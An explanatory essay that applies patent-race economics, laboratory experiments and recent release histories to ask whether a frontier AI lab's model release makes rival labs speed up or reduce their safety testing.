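# Does a frontier AI model release speed up rival labs and reduce their safety effort?

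## What a release could change, and how one would know

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time. Such models write software, answer questions in law or medicine, and work through long tasks with little supervision. Only a few companies, known as labs, build them. The main American labs are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Moonshot. The labs compete for the same customers and investors. Many people who work at them also worry that a capable enough model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, or could act in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop. Preventing these outcomes takes staff, computing power and time, and a lab has less of these to spare when it is in a hurry.

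When one lab releases a model that beats all the others, its rivals may speed up, carry on as before or give up, and they may put more or less effort into safety. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s in firms racing for a patent. The releases since ChatGPT's in November 2022 offer some evidence of how labs behave.

### Release, announcement and internal progress

A lab releases a model when it makes the model available to users outside the company. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on transparency at AI companies, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Under the law, a developer deploys such a model by making it available to a third party. Giving it to an outside tester does not count as deployment, and separate rules cover models that a company uses internally. A fixed threshold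 suits a regulator, but the relative sense of "frontier" is more useful for a question about rivalry, because a model can pass $10^{26}$ operations and still be behind rivals' models.

Labs generally use a new model themselves before anyone else does. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, say the interval is usually weeks or months, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that some models may never be released outside the company. For example, Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the company's safety report on the model, the *System Card* (2026). Anthropic announced the model and published test scores on 7 April, but gave access only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, largely because of the model's hacking abilities. Nolan (2026),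 in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that the public first got a model of that class, Fable 5, on 9 June. A rival could have reacted to rumours in March, to published scores in April, or to a product competing for its customers in June.

The deployment lag is the time between a lab having a capability and letting rivals see it. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders note that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, secret for about ten months. They think that labs now release much sooner after training, largely because of competition. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a mathematical model of two competing firms to show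 that a long lag lets one firm build a larger lead before the other can respond. In practice, though, secrets leak, and Buck and Anders remark that some labs are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, so the people who would respond to a release may already know what it reveals.

### Launch date, development pace and safety effort

A rival's launch date is the day it puts a model on the market. Its development pace is how fast its underlying capability grows, regardless of what it launches. Its safety effort is the time, staff and computing power it devotes to making a model less likely to cause harm, and its willingness to delay for that purpose. Each can change without the others, though discussions of "race dynamics" tend to conflate them.

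Alder and Birch are two invented labs. Alder releases the world's best model on 1 March. Birch has already finished training a model and plans to launch it on 1 June, after eight weeks of safety testing and a month of work on the product around it. It expects to finish training its next model in December. Here are some things Birch might do.

| Birch's choice | Launch of the finished model | Next model finished | Safety testing |
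|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the plan | 1 June | December | 8 weeks |
| Drop the month of product work | 1 May | December | 8 weeks |
| Move computing power from a video app to research | 1 June | October | 8 weeks |
| Halve the testing and spend the time on the product | 1 June | December | 4 weeks |

The launch on 1 May would leave Birch's testing intact and its models no more capable than they would otherwise have been, but reporters would notice it and write about a race. In the case where Birch loses four weeks of testing, no date changes. A release can also increase safety effort. Birch might read Alder's safety report, find it more thorough than its own, and hire outside testers without moving any dates.

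In practice, faster releases and reduced safety effort are linked. If a lab moves a launch up by a month once training is over, the time most likely comes out of product work or safety testing. An early launch is therefore a good reason to ask whether the lab cut testing, though it does not show that it did.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among serving customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Here too, a lab that wants to do more capability research can take the computing power from customers and leave safety alone. Shifting computing power also changes a lab's speed less than one might expect. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a lab that cuts its capability research share from 50 to 25 percent needs only 22.1 months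 for development that would otherwise take 18, because its stock of computing power keeps growing and it does the later work with more of it. So even good evidence that a lab has shifted resources doesn't directly show how much its pace has changed.

### Races, prizes and hazard rates

In a patent race, several firms spend on research and the first to succeed gets all or most of the reward. The prize is how much more a firm gains by finishing first than by finishing later. The race is winner-take-all if the other firms get little or nothing. Races for real patents come close to this, since only one firm can hold the patent. AI is much less clearly winner-take-all, because several labs sell broadly similar models at the same time.

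Nobody knows in advance when research will succeed, so economists describe it with a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan's example is a hazard of 1 percent a month, which over a year comes to a probability of about 11 percent. (It is slightly less than 12 because the event can happen only once.)

Suppose two firms each have a 5 percent monthly chance of making a discovery. They are equally likely to make it first, and the average wait is ten months. If one firm spends enough to double its rate to 10 percent, its chance of winning rises to 10/(10 + 5), or two in three, and the average wait falls to under seven months. Several models of AI competition treat disaster in the same way, as an event with some chance of happening in each period. A disaster would end every firm's profits, and it becomes more likely as firms push ahead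 faster than safety work allows.

The other firm will probably respond, and economists predict how by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium may not be good for anybody. If both firms double their spending, their odds are even again and each has paid twice as much, yet neither may want to cut back alone. To predict the response to a release, an economist puts one firm ahead in the model and works out the equilibrium from there. Sometimes there is more than one. Fudenberg and Koh find conditions under which all-out racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

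### The counterfactual problem

The effect of a release on a rival is the difference between what the rival did and what it would have done without the release, and nobody can observe the latter. The timing of rivals' releases is a poor substitute because labs release so often. In *The Release Clock*, a personal newsletter post, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship releases by seven labs between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Some of that drop came from more labs entering the field, but individual labs also sped up. OpenAI's average gap fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026.

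A lab's launch will often come soon after a rival's release by coincidence, as rough arithmetic shows. If a lab launches a model every 52 days regardless of what its rivals do, the chance that one of its launches falls within three weeks after a given rival release is 21 in 52, or about 40 percent. If it launches every 35 days, the chance is 60 percent. If a launch by any lab counts as a response, one will almost always occur within a month.

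OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is a useful test case because the evidence on whether a rival's release sped it up is mixed. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that about two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and put off other projects, including advertising, to concentrate on ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. The timing suggests that Gemini 3 prompted the release, but Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company had been building the model for many months, and executives said that outside customers had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, noted that this puts the model's completion before the code red. However, BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* relayed a report by the technology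 site The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December and moved it up under pressure from competitors.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Simo denied that the code red was why the model came out that particular week, and pointed instead to the months of work behind it. But a model that took months to develop can still be released early. If The Verge was right, the launch date moved by less than three weeks. Gemini 3 could have had little effect on how capable GPT-5.2 was. Neither account covers its effect on whatever OpenAI trained next.

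Frequent releases also make the pace of development harder to measure, because outsiders who see a lab's gains in smaller, more frequent instalments can mistake them for faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tries to correct for this by smoothing the data between releases. Three of its four measures still showed progress speeding up, mostly in mathematics and programming, and apparently with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, so the acceleration looks real. But a new technique that every lab adopted would produce the same acceleration even if no lab was responding to a rival. A rival's release would still have played a part if the other labs learned of the technique from it.

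### Which evidence counts for more

A documented change of plan is the best evidence available, because knowing the rival's earlier plan would settle most of these cases. The document could be a dated schedule, memo or court exhibit that includes the original launch date or testing period and, ideally, the reason for the change. Even this evidence can mislead, because plans slip. A lab that usually launches two months late, but launches on schedule just after a competitor's release, may well have hurried without changing its plan.

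Insider testimony comes next. Employees know a lot that outsiders don't, but they see only part of the company. Buck and Anders guess that working in a technical role at the company closes somewhat more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive. Some witnesses also have a grievance against the company or own shares in it, which may bias what they say.

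A company's own statements are weaker evidence, because the company has an interest in what people believe. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap and capable model had frightened American investors, Altman said that OpenAI would move up some of its releases, according to Fortune (2025). That December, Simo said that OpenAI was not reacting to Google. Both statements may have been true, but both were also what a company in OpenAI's position would want investors to hear. Altman's promise also doesn't show that OpenAI actually released anything earlier. A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a lab admits that it cut its testing short.

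Timing alone ranks last as evidence. It is more useful for ruling out an effect than for establishing one. If a rival finished training a model before anyone outside the leading lab knew of the leader's progress, none of that model's capability came from a wish to catch up.

A journalist's description of an internal document is almost as strong as evidence as the document itself, but the document may support some claims and not others. The code red memo records a change of plan about advertising and staff. It adds little to what the timing already suggests about the launch date of GPT-5.2. The only evidence on safety testing is Simo's assurance that OpenAI releases models when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

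### Imitation, indifference or a race to the top

The most familiar view is that a release pushes rivals to rush out imitations. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation, has called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worries that products appear before anyone fully understands how they behave. The usual example is ChatGPT, which Google followed with its own chatbot within four months. If West is right, rivals' records should show that they moved launch dates earlier and shortened testing after a release.

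Others think that releases hardly matter, because rivals were already working on their next models. Training a frontier model takes months, so a lab cannot quickly produce one in response to a rival's release. Nor can it easily move its safety researchers to capability research, since the skills differ. This argument seems right about a lab's next launch but is less convincing about its next budget, when a lab that thinks it is losing its lead can put new chips and new staff into capability research without taking anything away from its existing safety team.

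Anthropic has argued that a careful leader draws rivals towards better safety practice, which it calls a "race to the top". In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises to add safeguards as its models reached certain levels of capability. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months, but concedes that the policy mostly did not create the wider agreement about the risks that the company had hoped for. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and raises the concern that some may use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken theirs.

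The case that rivals imitated Anthropic's policy rests on timing and the company's account of its own influence, the same sort of evidence that looked weak for GPT-5.2. It also concerns a policy document, not a model release. To credit Anthropic's model releases, one would have to show that rivals copied the policy because Anthropic was at the frontier, and would have ignored it from a lab that was far behind. That will get harder to test because SB 53 requires large developers to publish such frameworks whether or not they want to imitate another lab.

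## How a follower's effort responds when the leader moves ahead

In some models of patent races, a firm that falls behind quits at once. In others it slows down, and in a few it works harder than the leader. The predictions differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about whether the follower can see the leader's progress, whether it can still get in front, and how much its past research helps. "Effort" in these models means spending on research, so their predictions concern a lab's development pace. The models don't include decisions to launch a finished product early or cut safety testing.

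### Contests in which nobody can lead

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, studied firms competing for a reward that goes only to the first to innovate. Each firm makes a single investment at the start, which sets its hazard rate (its chance of succeeding at any given moment) until some firm succeeds. When rivals invest more, a firm is more likely to waste its money, so it invests less. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, instead assumed that firms spend continuously and stop when the race ends. In their model, a firm spends more when its rivals do, because a fast rival will probably end the race soon and the firm won't have to keep up the higher spending for long.

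An AI lab pays salaries as it goes but commits to chips and data centres well ahead, so either economic model might describe how it responds to news of a rival's bigger budget. Neither can describe how it responds to a rival's better AI model, because in both, a firm that has done research for five years is no closer to success than one that has just started. Reinganum, an economist whose own model let firms vary their spending over time, called these earlier models static because each firm in them picks one level of investment. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) argued in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is not really a race, since no firm can ever pull ahead.

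### When a small lead ends the race

In the simplest model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any given moment (its hazard rate) rises with the time it has already spent on research. All firms work at the same intensity, so one that starts late stays behind. A single firm would make a profit, but two firms that both continued until the discovery would lose money. Under these assumptions, a lead of one day is enough to make the follower quit.

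Suppose that of the two invented labs, Alder starts a day before Birch. Early research runs at a loss, which a firm hopes to recover once its experience makes success likely. If both labs keep going, Alder will be the first to reach the point where it can expect a profit from continuing, even against a rival that never gives up. Birch would still expect a loss at that point and would have to drop out. Birch can foresee this before spending anything, so it never starts.

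Economists call it preemption when a lead makes the follower drop out. This can happen even when the follower has a good chance of winning. Discovery is partly luck in this model, and Birch would have had an almost even chance if it had stayed. It quits because it cannot become the favourite, and so cannot make Alder quit instead. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) reached a similar result for a race with a single prize. In that model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition can affect its behaviour only in the first stage of the race.

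This is hard to reconcile with the AI industry, where labs have kept competing for years while a few months behind the leader. One explanation is that the market is big enough for several of them. Another is leapfrogging, in which a follower overtakes the leader and becomes the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen.

First, a follower can overtake the leader by luck when research has stages. A firm has to make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patentable design, and the follower may happen to make it first despite having less experience. The follower is then closer to the patent, and the former leader may quit. For some values of the costs and the prize, the follower keeps trying for the preliminary invention until a certain date and drops out if it hasn't succeeded by then.

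The second is secrecy. Suppose each firm can see what its rival had done by the end of the last period, but not what it is doing now. In each period a firm can stand still, advance one unit, or advance two units at more than double the cost. A follower two or more units behind drops out. A follower one unit behind sometimes advances two units, because the leader may advance only one. If so, the follower draws level and may move ahead in the next period.

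Suppose the prize is 20, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 4. Alder needs one more unit and Birch needs two, and if they finish in the same period with equal totals, each has an even chance of the prize. If Birch always gave up, Alder would take the single step, and Birch would then do better to pay 4 for an even chance at 20. If Birch always took the double step, Alder would take it too and Birch would lose its 4. So each firm has to randomize. In equilibrium, Alder takes the double step 60 percent of the time and Birch takes it 30 percent of the time. Birch draws level only when it takes the double step and Alder doesn't, which happens 12 percent of the time.

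Halving the delay in seeing a rival's work also halves the largest lead at which a follower keeps competing. With no delay, any lead ends the race, because the follower knows that a leader watching it closely can always respond in time. AI labs generally see each other's models weeks or months late, so by this reasoning their secrecy helps keep followers in the race.

A follower can also stay in the race by changing what it works on. In *Two Ways to the Top*, firms can choose between ordinary research, which costs a follower more the further it falls behind, and a risky approach that rarely works but costs the same from any position. One success with either puts the follower in the lead. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the risky approach, so an outsider who measured only its ordinary research would wrongly think it was giving up.

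### A two-step race in numbers

The models discussed so far don't let the follower slow down without quitting, as a real firm can. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) let firms choose any level of effort. To win, a firm has to complete two steps, which one might think of as research and development. Each step takes an uncertain amount of time, and each firm learns immediately when the other completes the first step.

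In this model, the winner receives a prize of 1, the loser receives nothing, and the interest rate is 10 percent a year. A firm's effort $h$ is its hazard rate of completing its current step, so at an effort of 0.5 the step takes two years on average. Effort costs $h^2/2$ a year, so doubling it quadruples the annual cost. $V_{10}$ is the expected profit of a firm that has completed one step when its rival has completed none, $V_{01}$ is the rival's expected profit, and so on.

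It is easiest to begin at the end, with both firms on their last step. If the rival's effort is $k$, then

$$0.1\,V_{11} = h(1 - V_{11}) - k\,V_{11} - \tfrac{1}{2}h^2.$$

The left side is the required yearly return on the firm's position. The right side is the chance of winning times the gain from winning, minus the chance of losing times the loss, minus the cost of effort. The firm does best by setting $h = 1 - V_{11}$, so its effort equals what it would gain by finishing the step. The firms are in the same position, so $k = h$. Substituting both into the equation gives $1.5h^2 - 0.9h - 0.1 = 0$, so $h$ is about 0.70. With no rival, a firm on its last step would set its effort at only 0.36.

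When one firm is ahead, the leader stands to lose $V_{10} - V_{11}$ if the other catches up, and the follower is working for a tie:

$$0.1\,V_{10} = h_{10}(1 - V_{10}) - h_{01}(V_{10} - V_{11}) - \tfrac{1}{2}h_{10}^2$$

$$0.1\,V_{01} = h_{01}(V_{11} - V_{01}) - h_{10}V_{01} - \tfrac{1}{2}h_{01}^2$$

Each firm's effort again equals its gain from finishing its step, so $h_{10} = 1 - V_{10}$ and $h_{01} = V_{11} - V_{01}$. Likewise, $h_{00} = V_{10} - V_{00}$ at the start of the race. Solving backwards from the finish gives the following.

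| Position | Alder's effort | Birch's effort | Alder's expected profit | Birch's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has completed a step | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Alder has completed one | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Both have completed one | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When Alder completes the first step, Birch slows from 0.35 to 0.25 and cuts its spending in half, because completing the same step would now earn it at best a tie worth 0.30 instead of a lead worth 0.53. Alder speeds up because it is now one step from the whole prize, which it goes on to win about 83 percent of the time.

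If Birch draws level, which happens about 35 percent of the time, both firms raise their effort to 0.70. Birch now has a real chance of winning the prize, and Alder no longer has the lead that let it work at 0.47. The two firms' combined effort hardly changes when Alder takes the lead (0.70 to 0.72) but nearly doubles, to 1.39, when Birch catches up.

In this race, the follower slows down when the leader moves ahead, but both speed up when the follower catches up. If labs behaved the same way, a release that put one lab clearly ahead would discourage its rivals, while one that brought a trailing lab level with the leader would make every lab work harder, including the leader. DeepSeek's January 2025 model was closer to a catch-up than to a new lead. Altman's promise to move up OpenAI's releases is roughly what one would expect from a threatened leader, though he was talking about launch dates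 rather than effort.

Outsiders can easily mistake a close race for one in which the follower has fallen behind, because labs keep their best models private for a while. If Birch already has an unreleased model as good as the one Alder has just released, Birch learns from the release that the race is close. This is the situation in the last row of the table, even though the press will describe Birch as having fallen behind.

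Preemption returns if staying in the race is expensive. Suppose each firm must also pay 0.04 a year to keep its laboratory open. Both still enter, at an effort of 0.45, but Birch quits as soon as Alder completes the first step. Alder then reduces its effort slightly, to 0.44, because it no longer has a rival. Grossman and Shapiro found that a follower was most likely to quit when fixed costs were large, the prize was small, or firms discounted the future heavily. Running a frontier AI lab is very expensive, but the expected prize is also very large, so it is unclear whether a lab that fell behind would be likely to quit.

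Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both always speed up when the follower catches up. Their evidence that the follower slows down when it falls behind comes from simulations. They varied the prize, the costs and the discount rate widely and never found a case in which falling behind made a firm work harder. They did construct a counterexample by hand, in which firms can work at only two speeds and don't discount the future. Both firms work slowly until one completes the first step. The leader then switches to the fast speed, and the follower does the same because its rival has. This requires the leader's acceleration to affect the follower's effort more than the follower's own worse prospects do, which seems to need rather special assumptions.

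Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found much the same pattern in a different kind of race. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later version of their model, allows firms to differ and also finds that being behind discourages the follower, at least in the cases where its equations have exact solutions.

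### When past research still counts

Within each step of Grossman and Shapiro's race, a firm's past work is worth nothing until the step is complete. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, thought that this assumption was behind the discouraged follower, and dropped it. In his model a firm's hazard rate is

$$h = \lambda u + \gamma z^{\psi},$$

where $u$ is its current effort and $z$ is the knowledge it has built up. Effort adds to knowledge, and some knowledge is lost over time, for example when staff leave.

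In this model, a firm that knows a lot can reduce its effort because its past work may still bring success. The follower has less past work to rely on. When $\psi = 1$, each bit of knowledge helps as much as the last, and the follower spends more than the leader and closes the gap. Doraszelski found this in all of several hundred parameter combinations, excluding a few where the computation was unreliable. In one example, the follower starts with no knowledge against a rival that has a large stock of it. The follower has a 14 percent chance of being the winner if the race ends almost immediately, but a 28 percent chance over the whole race because it catches up a good deal.

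The result is weaker if knowledge has increasing returns. With $\psi = 2$, the follower outspent the leader at every stage in only 13 percent of the combinations. It often fell further behind at first and tried to catch up only once it had learned enough to make that worthwhile. The gap still closed in 68 percent of the combinations, partly because a leader with more knowledge loses more through forgetting.

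A follower may be working harder than the leader because the leader relaxed, not because the follower sped up. Doraszelski examined the follower's response separately and found that when a rival learned more, firms with little knowledge cut their effort and firms with a lot of knowledge increased it. The increase makes sense because the rival's progress means the race will probably end soon, so the firm won't have to spend heavily for long. On this account, a release could spur a follower with a strong research base and discourage a weaker one. In the races Doraszelski simulated, though, a firm's own growing knowledge affected its spending more than anything its rival did.

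Whether a leader can rely on past research without doing more work matters a lot for AI. In Doraszelski's formula, old knowledge can produce a discovery even if the firm stops working. He acknowledged that if old knowledge were useful only in combination with current effort, the leader would have more reason to keep working, and the results would move back towards the leader pulling further ahead. That sounds closer to an AI lab, whose accumulated methods and data are valuable but don't produce a better model until the lab pays for another round of training.

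Doraszelski's best argument for his model is that real followers do seem to try to catch up. In 1998 the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. The project, an established leader responding to a challenger, moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and, in his account, sharply increased its pace during 1999. Doraszelski also cites a study by Khanna of high-end computers, in which firms that fell behind the technological frontier tried to catch up, and one by Lerner of disk drives, in which firms trailing the industry leader were more likely to innovate.

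These studies are limited evidence of how followers respond when a leader moves ahead. A trailing disk-drive maker may innovate more because it can follow a path the leader has already found, and it might have innovated just as much if the leader had made no further progress.

### Laboratory races

Researchers can avoid this problem in the laboratory, where they decide who starts ahead. In *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), Zizzo had 36 people play a version of Harris and Vickers's 1987 race model and found only limited support for the theory. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps followers who were far behind. Investment mostly did not change with the gap as the theory predicts, and a widening gap did not leave the leader as the only one investing. Tied players did invest more as they approached the finish, but players in general invested more as they progressed, so this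 may have had little to do with rivalry.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 94 participants and 470 races, whose results were much closer to the theory. The experiment used the version of Fudenberg and colleagues' race in which a firm cannot see its rival's current move. In each round, two players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, costing 0, 0.2 or 0.8. The first to collect 16 points of knowledge won a prize of 20, worth 5 Canadian dollars. If both players invested in a round, each got an extra point of knowledge, to represent what firms learn from each other's research.

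Some races began level and others began with one player two or four points ahead. The players needed up to 16 points in the long races and up to 8 in the short ones. In theory, tied players should choose 2, a leader at least two points ahead should choose 1, and its follower should choose 0. (With a one-point gap, players should be unpredictable, as in the example of the 60 and 30 percent.)

| Position at the start of the round | Predicted effort | Average effort, long races | Average effort, short races |
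|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 if at least two points ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 if at least two points behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

As predicted, players put in the most effort when tied and the least when behind. But followers still spent far more than they should have. Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time, so much of the followers' spending was wasted. Leaders also overspent, probably because their followers kept competing.

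Followers seemed to learn. In the sessions that began with short races, their average effort fell from 0.97 in the first half to 0.59 in the second. In the sessions that began with long races, it fell from 1.10 to 0.95. Race length also changed between halves, but effort fell whichever length came first, so experience is the more likely cause. Zizzo's participants may have followed the theory less closely partly because their race was harder to understand. Their progress was uncertain, whereas Kassab and Xie's players knew exactly how far each choice would move them.

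An AI lab has far more expertise than a student playing for five dollars, but it has little experience of this particular race. Its executives also have reasons to keep going that the players lacked, since a chief executive who gives up loses the company's investors and staff, while a player who chose 0 waited for the next race. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect a discouraged lab to slow down less than the models predict, and little reason to expect it to quit.

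### Races in the patent office

Real patent races are difficult to study because the loser usually gets no patent. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found a way to identify both competitors. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone on 14 February 1876, and Bell got the patent. Firms still regularly file for the same invention at around the same time, because the American patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months and the second firm doesn't know that it has lost. When an examiner later rejects the second firm's claims because the first application already covers them, the rejection is evidence of a race.

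Thompson and Kuhn estimate that 10 to 11 percent of all patents were in a patent race, with more in information technology. This counts against models in which any lead makes the follower quit, because in those models few pairs of rivals would both get as far as filing. Many of these races lasted well into the development of the invention.

It is much weaker evidence on whether a visible lead slows a follower down. The method finds only races in which both firms kept going, so it cannot show what share of followers quit. Many of the losers it finds probably did not know they were behind. Their persistence fits the models in which firms see each other's progress late, and followers could still slow down sharply once they learn they are behind.

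Firms' behavior after the news arrived is therefore more informative. Firms that won a race were 11 percent more likely than the losers to do related research afterwards, and did 14 percent more of it. According to MIT Sloan, Thompson's business school, losers were almost three times as likely to abandon the invention, and those that carried on had to find a way around the winner's patent. Yet Thompson and Kuhn found that winning or losing a single race had no effect on a firm's total research spending. Large firms run many projects at once and win about as many races as they lose, so one defeat makes little difference to total spending. A frontier lab has fewer projects, and its main model accounts for much more of its business. But it too could drop a product after a rival's release and move the staff and computing power to something else. Its development pace would then depend on where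 it moved them.

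## How the size and division of the prize change the response

The loser gets nothing in most of the races described so far. But a lab that finishes second usually still has a product to sell, and how much it can earn from that product affects how hard it will work to finish first.

### The gap between first and second prize

Suppose Alder and Birch run the two-step race again, but the loser now receives 0.3. When both are on their last step, each firm's equation becomes

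$$0.1\,V_{11} = h(1 - V_{11}) + k(0.3 - V_{11}) - \tfrac{1}{2}h^2.$$

Only the middle term has changed. When the rival wins, the firm loses its position in the race but now receives 0.3 instead of nothing. The firm still sets $h = 1 - V_{11}$, but $V_{11}$ is now higher, so it gains less by winning and its effort falls from 0.70 to 0.53.

The middle column below shows the result of working backwards to the start. In the last column, the total prize is still 1, but the winner keeps 0.7 and has to leave 0.3 for the loser.

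| Position | Prizes 1 and 0 | Prizes 1 and 0.3 | Prizes 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has completed a step: effort of each | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Alder has completed one: Alder's effort | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Alder has completed one: Birch's effort | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Both have completed one: effort of each | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

A second prize lowers effort in every position. Whichever prizes are on offer, both firms work hardest when they are level, and Birch slows by roughly a third when Alder gets ahead.

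Effort depends mostly on the gap between the prizes. If the winner gets 1.3 and the loser 0.3, the total prize is larger but the gap is still 1, and the effort of level firms rises only from 0.70 to 0.72. By this reasoning, a fast-growing AI market does not make labs race much harder if the growth raises the runner-up's earnings as much as the leader's.

A firm alone on its last step would expect a profit of 0.64. If the second prize is larger than that, each firm does better when its rival finishes first, and both work less than they would with no rival. Denicolò and Franzoni (2010) raise this concern about patent law in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*. They argue that if inventors have to share the market with others who later make the same invention independently, the race may become a waiting game.

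However, a second prize can also keep a follower from quitting. When each firm had to pay 0.04 a year to keep its laboratory open, Birch quit as soon as Alder completed the first step. If the loser gets 0.3 for staying to the end, Birch's position at that point is worth about 0.22 and Birch carries on, at an effort of 0.22. So when laboratories are expensive to run, dividing the prize can make a follower respond more vigorously to a leader's progress, even though it would weaken the follower's effort if running costs were low.

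Graff Zivin and Lyons's *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* reports a field experiment with a large life sciences company in which a single prize produced significantly more novel innovations than the same money split among the ten best entries. The difference was much larger for teams than for individuals. This supports the idea that a bigger gap between winning and losing draws out more creative work, but the competition was a one-off, so no entrant had to decide whether to carry on after falling behind.

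*Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) shows that a single prize draws the most total effort from contestants when luck is moderate, but that sharing the prize draws more when extreme strokes of luck are fairly common (when luck has "heavy tails"). If first place usually goes to whoever got extremely lucky, extra work does little to secure it. The paper gives sales of creative and innovative products as an example, and these may well include AI models. But *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023) finds that a single prize again draws the most effort if contestants can choose how much risk to take, as a lab can when it picks a research direction.

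### When there is always another race

After a lab releases the best AI model, it and its rivals start on the next one. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, studied whether the same firm keeps winning when two firms compete for one new technology after another. He called the pattern "increasing dominance" when the leader keeps extending its lead, and "action-reaction" when the firm that is behind wins the next race, so that the lead alternates.

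In his model, each new technology lowers production costs and goes to whichever firm is willing to spend more on it. The winner becomes the low-cost firm, even if it was far behind. Who wins depends on how the firms compete for customers.

For example, suppose that customers buy 40 − p units when the price is p, that Alder can make a unit for 7 and Birch for 10, and that a new technology would cut the cost to 4. If the firms sell identical products and compete on price, the firm with the lower cost undercuts the other and takes the whole market. If they compete on quantity, each chooses how much to produce, the price settles at the level that sells it all, and both make money.

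| How the firms compete | Profits if Alder gets the technology | Profits if Birch gets it | Most Alder would pay | Most Birch would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On price | Alder 180, Birch 0 | Alder 0, Birch 99 | 180 | 99 |
| On quantity | Alder 196, Birch 64 | Alder 100, Birch 169 | 96 | 105 |

Under price competition, Alder outbids Birch because it would earn nothing if it fell behind, and because it makes more from a lead over a rival with old technology than Birch could make from a lead over Alder. Under quantity competition, Alder would still earn 100 if it lost, so it has less at stake and Birch outbids it. In general, the firm that is behind wins if the two firms together would earn more when closely matched than when far apart.

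Vickers proved that these patterns can continue through a whole series of races. If the firm that is behind always makes zero profit, the leader wins every time. He only conjectured the link to price and quantity competition, and his model leaves out luck. For AI, the lesson is that the lead is more likely to change hands when the lab in second place still earns a good profit.

In a repeated race, a leader that improves its product replaces some of its own sales, so it may gain less from the next innovation than a challenger would. *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect* (Parra, 2019) shows that this matters less as the leader's patent nears expiry, because the leader has less left to earn from the old product. An AI lab that expects a rival to match its best model within months is in much the same position, so fear of replacing its own product should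 hardly slow it down.

By contrast, Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, points out that a leader saves money by staying ahead. Both firms work hardest when they are level, so a leader that lets its rival catch up loses revenue and must also spend more to compete. In his model, this makes the leader work harder than the follower in every period but the last.

### Racing to escape a close rival

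Competition may give evenly matched firms a further reason to work hard, because it reduces their profits. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, call this the escape-competition effect. Two labs with equally good models may have to cut prices until neither earns much. Fiercer competition lowers their current profits but not what either would earn by getting ahead, so it makes a lead more attractive.

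In the model by Aghion and colleagues, competition encourages close rivals to innovate but discourages a firm that is already far behind. That firm makes no profit, and one innovation would only bring it level with the leader. The fiercer the competition between level firms, the less it gains by catching up.

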